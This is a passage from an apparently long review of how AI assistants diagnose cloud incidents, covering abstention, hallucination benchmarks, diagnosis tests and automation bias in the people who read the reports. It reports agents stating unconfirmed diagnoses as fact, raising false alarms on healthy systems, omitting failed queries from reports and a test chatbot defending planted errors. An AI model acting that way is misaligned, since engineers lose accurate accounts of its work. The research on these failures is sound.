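Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to read the activity of these parts and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It also worked on question sets that were not in its training data. So at least some unsupported answers come from a model failing to use information it has, and a model can use that information better without answering less often.

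An operations team could copy this only with an open model, since it needs access to the model's internal activity. It may also do little to catch mistakes like the capacity diagnosis, where the telemetry contained an answer and Claude misread it. A model that misreads a graph may have no internal doubt to detect.

### Training the model or checking its answers

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting the model Qwen3-14B to abstain at the right times. They first trained the model itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. The second method left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers.

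The researchers tried four versions of the reinforcement learning, three times each. The versions differed in how many sampled answers they compared at once, whether the model practised each question under one threshold or several, and whether the penalty for a wrong answer changed with the threshold in the prompt. None produced consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so a developer with far more computing power might get a different result.

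The selector learned from 8,000 examples, with four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. Given only a question and a proposed answer, it learned to predict whether the answer was right. Terven and colleagues compared it with a simpler filter that used the original model's P(True) score, corrected on a separate set of graded answers.

On new trivia questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, the filter let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Per 100 questions, both gave between four and five wrong answers, but the selector recognised more of the good answers and so gave about 26 right ones, compared with the filter's 16.

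The gain partly depends on the grading, which required an exact match with a list of accepted answers and could mark a correct but unusually worded answer as wrong. The selector still did better in a partial review by people. The more serious limitation is that it did not beat always abstaining on a second set of questions.

### Frontier models on AA-Omniscience

These three papers mostly used models much smaller than the ones companies now sell. For the strongest models, the best current evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software, each with a short, exact answer. One example is which error JavaScript throws if a program tries to delete "super.prop". Models get no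 documents or tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" means that the answer is true but not precise enough, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer instead of an abstention or a partial one:

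hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Models have improved a great deal on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, where the main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of questions right and answered 81% of the rest wrongly (its hallucination rate), or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67, which means it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions.

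Figures from different versions of the test shouldn't be combined. For the October 2026 update, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected flawed ones. The test now has 3,000 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old version (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) but 4% on the new one. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell only from 51% to 50%.

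The hallucination rate can also mislead when read alone. Fable 5.2 gave 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions, so its rate is 12 out of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 57%. If it correctly answered one more of the questions it now leaves open, its rate would rise to 12 out of 20, or 60%, even though it made no more mistakes. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is a better measure for comparing models.

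The page for the current version lists hallucination rates of 4% for both Argon and a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, with Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% at the high setting. The table compares Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting with both Google models at high. Its last three columns show the number of right answers minus the penalty for wrong ones.

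| Model | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Penalty 0.25 (threshold 20%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 57% | 12 | 76 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | 4.6 | 57 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | 2.1 | 47 | 42 | 29 |

Fable is clearly the best of the three when mistakes do little harm, as at the hotel site, where the threshold is 20%. The three are almost equal at the bank's threshold of 75%, and their order reverses at higher thresholds.

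The penalty at which one model overtakes another is the difference in their right answers divided by the difference in their wrong ones. Argon gives 31 fewer right answers than Fable and about 9.9 fewer wrong ones, so it overtakes Fable when the penalty for a wrong answer is 31/9.9, or about 3.1, times the credit for a right one. Carbon overtakes Fable at a penalty of about 2.8, and Argon overtakes Carbon at about 3.9. The published figures are rounded, so these penalties are approximate, especially the last.

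With a penalty above about 6.6, Fable's score would be negative, so a system that never answered would do better. That score comes from Fable following the test's general instruction to abstain when unsure. But a team could add a selector that blocks Fable's less certain answers, and because Fable knows more, the selector would have more right answers to choose from.

A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at recognising its guesses. On the old version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% vs 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% vs 63.6%), giving nearly two more wrong answers per 100 questions. Their overall scores were the same because the test deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. With any larger penalty, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5.

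Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the kind of change that Kalai and colleagues want. In its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of general ability, avoiding hallucinations on this test now counts for 5% of the total score, and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%.

### From closed-book questions to an assistant with tools

A closed-book test such as AA-Omniscience helps assess the background knowledge an operations assistant relies on, such as what an error code means or how a database behaves when it runs out of connections. An assistant that invents such facts can misread accurate telemetry. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search well, and that one that misjudges its own limits may skip a tool it needs or call one it doesn't need.

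In a closed-book test, a model without the answer can only guess or abstain. During an incident it can often run a query, so the more useful skill is identifying which missing fact would settle the question. An assistant with a high hallucination rate might do well if it always looks things up, but even one with a low rate could be misled by what it finds, as when Amazon's AI tool based its advice on an outdated wiki page. Having a source might even make the assistant more confident in a wrong answer.

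Each question also has one correct answer, whereas an incident can have several contributing causes, and the available data may fit more than one explanation. Tests of fault diagnosis with incomplete data are closer to that problem.

The instructions probably matter too. In AA-Omniscience, models are told that abstaining is better than being wrong, but an operations assistant may be told to find the root cause. Moon's experiment suggests that a single line in the prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains, at least in small models.

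An assistant with tools can also fail to mention a problem it ran into, and for an engineer that can be as harmful as a wrong answer. If an assistant tried to read the payment service's logs and couldn't, "I found no errors in the payment service" would be true but would wrongly suggest that the service was healthy. A better confidence estimate might not help, because the assistant could be quite sure that it had found no errors. The program that runs the assistant's queries already detects which ones fail, so it could attach a list of them to every report, whether or not the model mentions them.

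## What assistants do when the data cannot identify the fault

Real outages are a poor test of how an assistant handles data that fits more than one fault, because a wrong diagnosis could mean that the data was inadequate or that the assistant misread it. A better test uses failures that nobody could diagnose from the data provided.

### Different faults, identical data

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) created such failures in simulated AI agents. Each agent has to update one record, such as a support ticket or an order. Its telemetry shows what each component did, including the planning, memory and retrieval components.

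Zhu and Pu caused a failure by making one component of an agent pick a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong at first, but several steps later the agent looks up the reference, updates the wrong record and fails a final check. For example, an agent that should close ticket A might close ticket B. The planning component picked the wrong reference in one run and the memory component did in the matching run, but both runs closed the same wrong ticket and failed the same check.

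When the telemetry included the chosen reference, most of the models could usually find the fault's origin. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each identified the exact step in 97.2% of failures, but Qwen 3.7 Max did so in only 33.8%. Hiding the reference makes the data from the two runs byte-for-byte identical. If a model then names a single origin, the evidence doesn't support its answer, even if the answer is right.

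Telemetry that is good enough to detect a failure can be almost useless for finding its cause. In one test, Zhu and Pu kept only basic fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording telemetry. The models still detected nearly every failure, but they identified the step at fault at most 0.5% of the time. About 99% of their answers named a later symptom.

To test abstention, Zhu and Pu gave five models the matched pairs and let them either name one origin or reply that the evidence was insufficient. Each pair came in a data-rich version, which hid only enough to make the two runs look identical, and a sparse version, which showed as little as possible. They also gave the models versions with enough data to identify the origin, to count needless abstentions.

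### Who abstained

The first prompt told the models to abstain if the evidence didn't support a single origin. Another told them to try to eliminate rival origins before answering. The table shows how often each model named an origin on the data-rich pairs, and how often it abstained on similarly detailed data that did identify the origin.

| Model | Unsupported answers, plain prompt | Unsupported answers, elimination prompt | Needless abstentions, plain prompt | Needless abstentions, elimination prompt |
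|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 shows that a model can abstain when the data cannot identify the fault and still answer when they can. GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished these cases less well, abstaining on about a quarter of those it could have solved and answering 44% of those it couldn't. DeepSeek and Qwen never abstained on these pairs, whatever the prompt.

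On the sparse pairs, no model gave a valid answer that named an origin. Zhu and Pu don't explain why, but the sparse data probably contained nothing that looked like a cause. The data-rich pairs still showed the agent looking up the wrong record, updating it and failing the check, and a model could mistake one of these consequences for the origin. Under the elimination prompt, most of the unsupported answers did name such later events.

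These answers were therefore less accurate than choosing randomly between the two possible origins. In a related test that also hid the chosen reference, the five models picked the step that looked up that reference 98.1% of the time and never picked the true origin. If extra detail makes models more likely to answer, real outages may be especially risky because they tend to produce a lot of telemetry about symptoms.

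The perfect result on the sparse pairs may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. Zhu and Pu didn't count malformed replies as answers, so a reply in the wrong format counted as not naming an origin. This probably happened often with DeepSeek and Qwen, which responded correctly in only 38% and 39% of all cases under the plain prompt. If they had correctly abstained on every sparse pair, they would have solved fewer than 30% of the identifiable cases, yet both solved more than 80% in a separate test with the same fields visible.

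### The price of the elimination prompt

The elimination prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unsupported answers by about 31 per 100 unidentifiable failures but added about 10 needless abstentions per 100 identifiable ones. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common each kind of failure is.

If a team has 1,000 incidents and the data cannot identify the fault in 100 of them, the prompt would prevent about 31 unsupported answers and withhold about 87 diagnoses. If all of those diagnoses would have been right, the prompt would be worth using only if a wrong answer did nearly three times as much harm as a right one does good. If the data could not identify the fault in 500 incidents, the prompt would prevent 153 unsupported answers and withhold about 49 diagnoses, so it would be worth using even if a wrong answer did only a third as much harm as a right one does good.

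Across all the cases, the elimination prompt raised GPT-5.5's share of correct responses from 74.1% to 86.1%, and Claude Opus 5's from 93.4% to 97.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained one point, while DeepSeek and Qwen each lost about 12 points. On a new set of failures, the prompt reduced unsupported answers for every model except Qwen. A team should therefore test such a prompt on its own model before relying on it.

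The experiment also differs from an outage. The traces are synthetic and come from AI agents rather than cloud services, and the main tests use a single type of fault. Real failures are harder to trace. On public records of agents that had failed naturally, the five models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of cases, even with full data. Zhu and Pu also replaced hidden fields with a marker, which showed the models that data was missing, but there is no such marker when a real system never records a log entry.

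The models also had only two choices. An engineer would get more from a partial answer such as "either the planning component or the memory component chose the wrong record" than from "insufficient evidence". A team could build a more realistic test by taking an old incident, hiding the log entry that identified the cause, and having an engineer confirm that the remaining data also fits another fault. The team could then give credit for naming both possibilities.

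### Scoring the evidence before the diagnosis

An assistant can also report the probability that its diagnosis is correct and let the engineer decide whether the evidence is strong enough. In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to attach reliable probabilities to diagnoses of real cloud incidents. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and they took their data from a company they call CompanyX.

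GPT-4, the best model tested, was right in 43.4% of cases, and its wrong diagnoses were hard to recognise. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an attempted operating system upgrade. GPT-4 diagnosed outdated firmware and recommended updating it, but the real cause was a bug in how the operating system numbered groups of processors.

To estimate confidence in a proposed diagnosis, a program first finds about 15 similar past incidents with known causes. Before seeing the diagnosis, GPT-4 considers whether these incidents provide enough evidence to reason about the new one. It writes several analyses and gives repeated yes-or-no verdicts on each. The share of "yes" verdicts becomes an evidence score.

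In the second step, GPT-4 receives the diagnosis and rates how plausible it is given the same past incidents. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 incidents to work out how to convert the two scores into a probability, then tested the method on 3,000 others.

They measured calibration by sorting the diagnoses into bands of similar confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

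calibration error = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of diagnoses in band m, and n is the total. The earlier Assistant B gave 60 diagnoses at 95% confidence and was right in 90% of them. It gave another 40 at 85% confidence and was right in 40% of them. Its error is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.21.

For GPT-4's diagnoses, the full method's stated confidence was off by about 8 percentage points on average (an error of 0.082), compared with about 16 points (0.157) for the plausibility rating alone. The evidence score also improved calibration for the four weaker set-ups that Zhang and colleagues tried. When past incidents offered little evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong diagnoses too high and right ones too low, and the evidence score helped correct these ratings.

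Good calibration alone doesn't show that the method can tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. People checked the diagnoses with at least 80% confidence and judged 86% of them highly similar to the true cause, which is some evidence that high confidence scores were meaningful. But that result doesn't show how many diagnoses reached 80% confidence. GPT-4 did most of the other marking by comparing diagnoses with the known causes, and some of its marks may be wrong.

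The evidence score relies on past incidents being a good guide. If a new fault produces the same symptoms as an old one, GPT-4 could find plenty of apparent evidence for the old cause and rate it highly.

### Invented causes and skipped checks

In later work, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested how models diagnose incidents from limited information. For *CloudIR-Bench*, they collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause and asked models to infer it from the remaining text, without tools.

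In July 2022, for example, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. A model's diagnosis was "a failure in the file upload functionality", likely due to the "backend service, API, or database". The first part repeats the symptom, and the rest could apply to almost any website. The actual cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, the system that distributes traffic among servers. The summary given to the model didn't contain enough information to identify this cause, so the model should have abstained or asked for a list of recent changes.

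People checked 375 causes predicted by three models and found 99 correct, though most of those lacked detail. Of the 276 that earned no credit, 84 contained invented facts and 73 had faulty reasoning, while the models declined to name a cause in only 16. These were older models, including GPT-4.1, and newer ones may abstain more often.

Tran and colleagues also found that common automatic scores rewarded the made-up explanation of the file-upload failure. These scores measure how closely a prediction's wording matches that of the official cause, which also mentions users and file uploads. A developer who relied on them could choose a model that restates symptoms fluently.

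Models with tools often have the opposite problem of giving the right answer without checking it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) created 754 faults in two demonstration applications, recorded the state of the system each time, and had 11 models investigate the recordings. The models chose what to query, such as a service's logs or settings. For each fault, experts had listed the facts needed to confirm the cause and the different ways to establish those facts.

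GPT-5 named the right component and type of fault in 68% of cases on each application. But it made nearly half of these correct diagnoses without collecting all the necessary evidence (33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other).

In one investigation, a login service couldn't reach its database. The service was trying port 34001 and the connection failed, so the model reported that the port number was wrong. The diagnosis was correct, but the model never looked up the port the database used, which was 3306. The connection would have failed even with the right port if the database had been down. An engineer who trusted the report would still have had to find the right port number.

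To find out why the evidence was incomplete, Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct but unconfirmed diagnoses from three models. In 73, the model stopped at a telling error message or event without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it guessed between explanations that its evidence couldn't distinguish. In the remaining five, it confirmed the cause in a valid way that the experts hadn't listed.

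Stopping at the first revealing message works when each such message usually has one cause, but some faults leave no such message. The hardest faults in the larger application slowed the system down while its services still appeared healthy. GPT-5 diagnosed none of them correctly, and the best model got 29% right.

An assistant that reports unconfirmed diagnoses as facts will look reliable as long as its shortcuts work. If it labelled its guesses, it would have to list the port number as observed and the mismatch as inferred, which would reveal the problem in a way that accuracy figures alone won't.

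### Missing evidence and misread evidence

If an assistant never looked up the database's port, one more query would supply the missing evidence. Further queries may not help an assistant that found the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how the two problems differ. They ran the model GLM-5.1 first in a basic loop of reasoning and queries, then inside Codex. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and it organises longer investigations. On the larger application, the average number of queries rose from 10 to 17, and the share of investigations that collected all the necessary evidence rose from 38% to 81%. Accuracy rose much less, from 55% to 67%.

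Codex had complete evidence in 81% of its investigations but reached the right diagnosis in only 67%, so in at least 14% it had complete evidence and was still wrong. As an assistant gets better at gathering evidence, misreading it can account for a larger share of its remaining errors.

Some models misread evidence much more often than others. GPT-5 had complete evidence but gave a wrong diagnosis in 3.9% and 1.5% of cases on the two applications, compared with 21.7% and 18.1% for the small model Qwen3-14B. Running more queries can also create misleading evidence. For example, some agents tested a healthy service on the wrong port and then treated the failed connection as part of the outage.

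In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) separated the two problems by keeping the evidence fixed. They used OpenRCA, a public test in which models search large amounts of telemetry for a fault's location, type and start time. They observed that the test's standard agent often skips files and "tends to select the first detected anomaly".

Their own system extracts the anomalies in advance, so they could change its instructions without changing the evidence. Using GPT-5.2, it fully solved 11 of 78 cases on one deployment. It solved 28 after they used its failures on another deployment to write rules about which signals distinguish which faults.

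In a separate run without those rules, deleting an instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly raised the number from 11 to 19. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the first anomalies in a recording were often left over from the previous fault. In the deployment they examined, faults typically occurred less than 27 minutes apart, and each recording lasted 30 minutes. This was a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result shows how a reasonable rule can mislead an assistant that already has the right data.

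It is harder to establish whether the data was ever sufficient to identify the fault. Gopal and Krishnan gave another agent the right answers and asked it to trace each one back through the evidence. The faulty component showed anomalies in 69 of 70 cases. But an investigator who already knows the answer can find evidence that supports it but would not have been enough to identify it. Given one of Zhu and Pu's identical pairs, such an agent could probably have argued for either origin. Teams that review an assistant's mistakes after an outage should watch for the same hindsight bias.

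### False alarms in healthy systems

When nothing is wrong, the assistant should say so, but a long search gives it more material to misinterpret. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, asked four AI agents three questions each about a demonstration shop that was working normally. Two agents each reported a non-existent incident for two of their three questions, and the other two raised no false alarms.

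One agent, asked for a root cause, found connection errors in the checkout logs and blamed a restart from 74 minutes earlier. Another agent tried to test the checkout service, but the program it needed wasn't available. It took the failed test as proof that checkout was down and described how the outage was affecting other services. It also blamed real but unrelated security-certificate errors for a problem with checkout.

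All four agents worked longer on the healthy shop than on one with a real fault. Claude Code never raised a false alarm, but it took almost six minutes per question on the healthy shop, compared with about a minute and a half on a faulty one. Dalal and colleagues argue that an agent working from raw telemetry has no clear point at which to stop looking.

The study comes from Causely, a company that sells a continuously updated map of a system's dependencies and likely faults for agents to use. The agents raised four false alarms without the product and one with it. Dalal and colleagues have an obvious interest in this result, and 12 questions put to agents running on cheaper models are too few to estimate how common false alarms are. The examples are more useful than the rates because they show how an agent can start from a real observation and report an outage that didn't happen.

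A rule to abstain when the evidence is weak might not have prevented these mistakes, because an assistant that believes its evidence is strong won't apply the rule. The agent that reported checkout as down had a failed test to cite, and Claude had a real graph when it mistook Palcuie's lost cache for a shortage of capacity. Asking an assistant to rule out other explanations is more likely to work, but only if it thinks of the right one, such as a broken test.

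Teams can review the queries behind their assistant's wrong diagnoses to find out which problem they have. If the assistant never retrieved the fact that would have corrected the diagnosis, the team can give the assistant better access or require another check. If the fact was in the query results, the team could add a rule for interpreting that signal, as Gopal and Krishnan did, or have someone else examine the results before reading the diagnosis.

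## Why people trust polished guesses and whether hedges help

An assistant's wrong diagnosis does harm only if an engineer believes it. Psychologists studied a similar problem with cockpit computers long before language models existed. They call it automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

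*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a landmark. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map never were.

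The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students working without it missed 0.18. Missing a problem because the aid missed it is called an omission error. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Following an aid's wrong instruction is called a commission error, and nearly a quarter of the students with the aid made all six.

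The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which matches the results for the events that the aid missed but not the overall score.

An operations assistant can cause both kinds of error. An engineer makes a commission error by following its advice from an outdated wiki page when a check would have shown the advice was wrong. If the engineer looks only at the services in the assistant's report and misses a fault in another one, that is an omission error. Wording can help with commission errors, but hedging the reported cause does little to direct the engineer to a service the report never mentions.

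The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action. People may rely on a system they only half trust because it saves time or effort. Telling engineers that an assistant makes mistakes may therefore change their opinion of it more than their behaviour.

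### Fluency read as competence

The cockpit aid gave short commands, but a language model also gives reasons, usually in good prose. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that readers can mistake polished writing for reliable information, especially when a model imitates an expert's citations, structure and assertive tone.

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 members of the US public. In the first experiment, 122 of them read exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

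The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did, with a ROC AUC of 75% to 78%, compared with 59% to 60% for readers (50% is chance). Internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations didn't convey most of it to readers. On the exam questions, readers tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

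A second experiment, with the other 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Readers were more confident in longer explanations but no better at judging them, with a ROC AUC of 54% for the long versions and 57% for the nine-word ones.

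These explanations came from older models, such as GPT-3.5, and contained no links to evidence that a reader could check. A long incident report with links to graphs does give an engineer evidence to check, but an engineer who only skims it could be just as impressed by its length.

Expertise probably helps people judge answers, but only when they read closely. In Steyvers and colleagues' exam experiments, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the answers. An example from operations is more encouraging. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant of that name, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and posts diagnoses in a company's Slack chat. Two raters scored its reports on ten faults that the researchers had planted in a test cluster. A practising on-call engineer then settled the raters' disagreements and lowered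 several scores on which they had agreed.

In one of these reports, ARGUS correctly found that a program couldn't start because its software image didn't exist. It then recommended a command for looking up the image in Amazon's registry, but the image came from Docker Hub, a different registry. Both raters had given the recommendation full marks for being concrete enough to execute, even though it would have sent an engineer to the wrong registry.

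### Anchoring on the first explanation

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one hears, so later evidence changes one's mind less than it should. An assistant that replies within two minutes of an alarm will often supply that first answer.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's replies to 77 participants recruited from two universities. Participants had to rank items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. For example, the chatbot might claim that matches were crucial on the moon because oxygen was limited. It defended such errors when challenged. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and the researchers compared these logs with how much the false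 information had affected each person's final answers.

People who kept few of the chatbot's errors tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot and to edit what they pasted. In the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it before each decision, while others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.

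Another group of nine people had doubts but accepted the errors anyway. They paused, typed and deleted, and asked follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant who had argued with the chatbot reported that "it convinced me". These people noticed a problem but tried to resolve it by asking the chatbot that had made the mistake. An engineer who asks an assistant, "Are you sure it's a capacity problem?" does the same thing. Measuring traffic at the edge servers would be a real check, because the result doesn't depend on the assistant.

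The behaviours recorded in the logs accompany over-reliance but may not cause it. The tasks also carried little risk, and the researchers had told the chatbot to stick to its answers when challenged, whereas an ordinary model might have changed them.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may do something similar to anchoring. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may generate whatever explanation fits that answer best, much as people justify choices they have already made. If this conjecture is right, a persuasive explanation is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because the model could have written an equally persuasive one for a different cause.

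### Checking less after a run of good answers

The better an assistant is, the more pointless it feels to check its work. An engineer who spends three minutes verifying each of 20 correct diagnoses has used an hour and found no errors. It is understandable to stop checking then, and it may even be sensible if the assistant is accurate enough.

However, a run of good answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will get ten diagnoses in a row right about 11% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time will do so about 60% of the time. Ten successes in a row are therefore between five and six times as likely from the better assistant, but there is still a real chance that they came from the one that gets one diagnosis in five wrong. The run may also consist mostly of routine alarms, which are weak evidence of how the assistant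 would handle an unusual one, or include a wrong diagnosis that looked correct because the outage ended by itself.

All six on-call engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed about ARGUS said they would come to trust it by watching it get things right, and would give it more power only gradually. This is reasonable if they confirm each result and judge each kind of task separately, since a good record of identifying causes wouldn't justify trusting its repairs.

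### Time pressure and fatigue

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept an answer when checking it would take more time or attention than they can spare. The students in Skitka's study had to keep steering while they watched the gauges. Liu and colleagues gave people 15 minutes per task, and they acknowledge that some of the careless behaviour in their logs could have been a way of finishing on time.

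An on-call engineer often has even less time to spare, with customers affected and colleagues asking for updates. Four of the six ARGUS engineers found its reports too dense to read during an active incident. One realised in the interview that they routinely scrolled past the opening sections to find the summary. A warning outside the summary could easily go unread.

None of these experiments tested people who had just been woken by an alarm, so the effect of fatigue on this kind of work is only a reasonable guess.

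### Reported caution and actual behaviour

Engineers generally describe themselves as careful. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Ten were DevOps engineers, whose work is probably the closest to on-call duty. Most respondents said they wouldn't be comfortable using AI-written code in production without human review.

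But about half said they often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they often relied on one instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings. Senior practitioners turned to the model first less often than others did. People who work this way can still review every line of code, but they risk getting their understanding of the problem from the same model that wrote the code. The respondents were not a representative sample, so the exact shares matter less than the contrast.

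The ARGUS interviews provide some evidence that professionals don't follow assistants blindly. All six engineers used ARGUS's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, but all six questioned its recommended fixes. One said they would "fully trust it" if it left the fixes out. Senja and colleagues also write that engineers "verify each command before running it".

That remark appears in their discussion of the study's limitations, and they didn't observe anyone verifying commands. The engineers were also assessing a tool built at their own company, which might have made them judge it more favorably. Even a careful check of a command wouldn't show that the diagnosis behind it was right.

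The interviews include two examples of how this caution can fail. In a real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because it couldn't download its software image. The underlying cause was a clean-up policy that had deleted the image from Amazon's registry. ARGUS had no access to that registry's settings, and its report gave no sign that anything was missing. In the other example, an engineer skipped their usual check of the cluster because ARGUS had already named a missing image, though this was probably a sensible shortcut.

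Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave members of the public answers from an AI search engine, with links to sources. The groups who saw these answers said they had based 64% to 72% of their final answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but the logs recorded clicks on a link in only 31% to 35% of cases. Some people may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

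People can also misremember what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots through simulated flights with faulty automation. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they sometimes remembered seeing expected signals that had never appeared. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers tried to create that feeling by imposing accountability, but performance didn't change significantly.

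A team that wants to know whether its engineers verify diagnoses should look at its records rather than ask the engineers. A labelled guess makes this easier because it includes a specific check, and the team can count how often someone ran that check before changing the system.

### Adding a hedge

The experiments on wording tested members of the public and students, not working engineers. Kim and colleagues ran one of the earlier experiments in 2023 with 404 online workers. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. These answers were right for four of the eight questions.

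One group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", at the start of half of the AI's answers. Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
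|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both, and those effects could have been due to chance.

Because the AI was right exactly half the time, the averages also give a rough idea of which answers people rejected:

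share of wrong answers accepted ≈ agreement − accuracy + 50%

This gives 67% without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges. A similar calculation suggests that people in both groups accepted nearly all of the AI's right answers. These figures are approximate because Kim and colleagues adjusted the averages statistically. But in their own exploratory analysis, they also attribute the gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers, and they report that some over-reliance remained. By this estimate, people who saw the hedges caught about half of the wrong answers. In the earlier example of a 60% guess with a large downside, engineers had to catch about 81% for the guess to be worth showing.

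The hedges seem to have worked partly by making people warier in general. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions where the AI hedged and 73.6% where it didn't, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. This wariness is useful when half the answers are wrong, but with an assistant that is right nine times out of ten, it could mostly waste time or lead people to reject good diagnoses.

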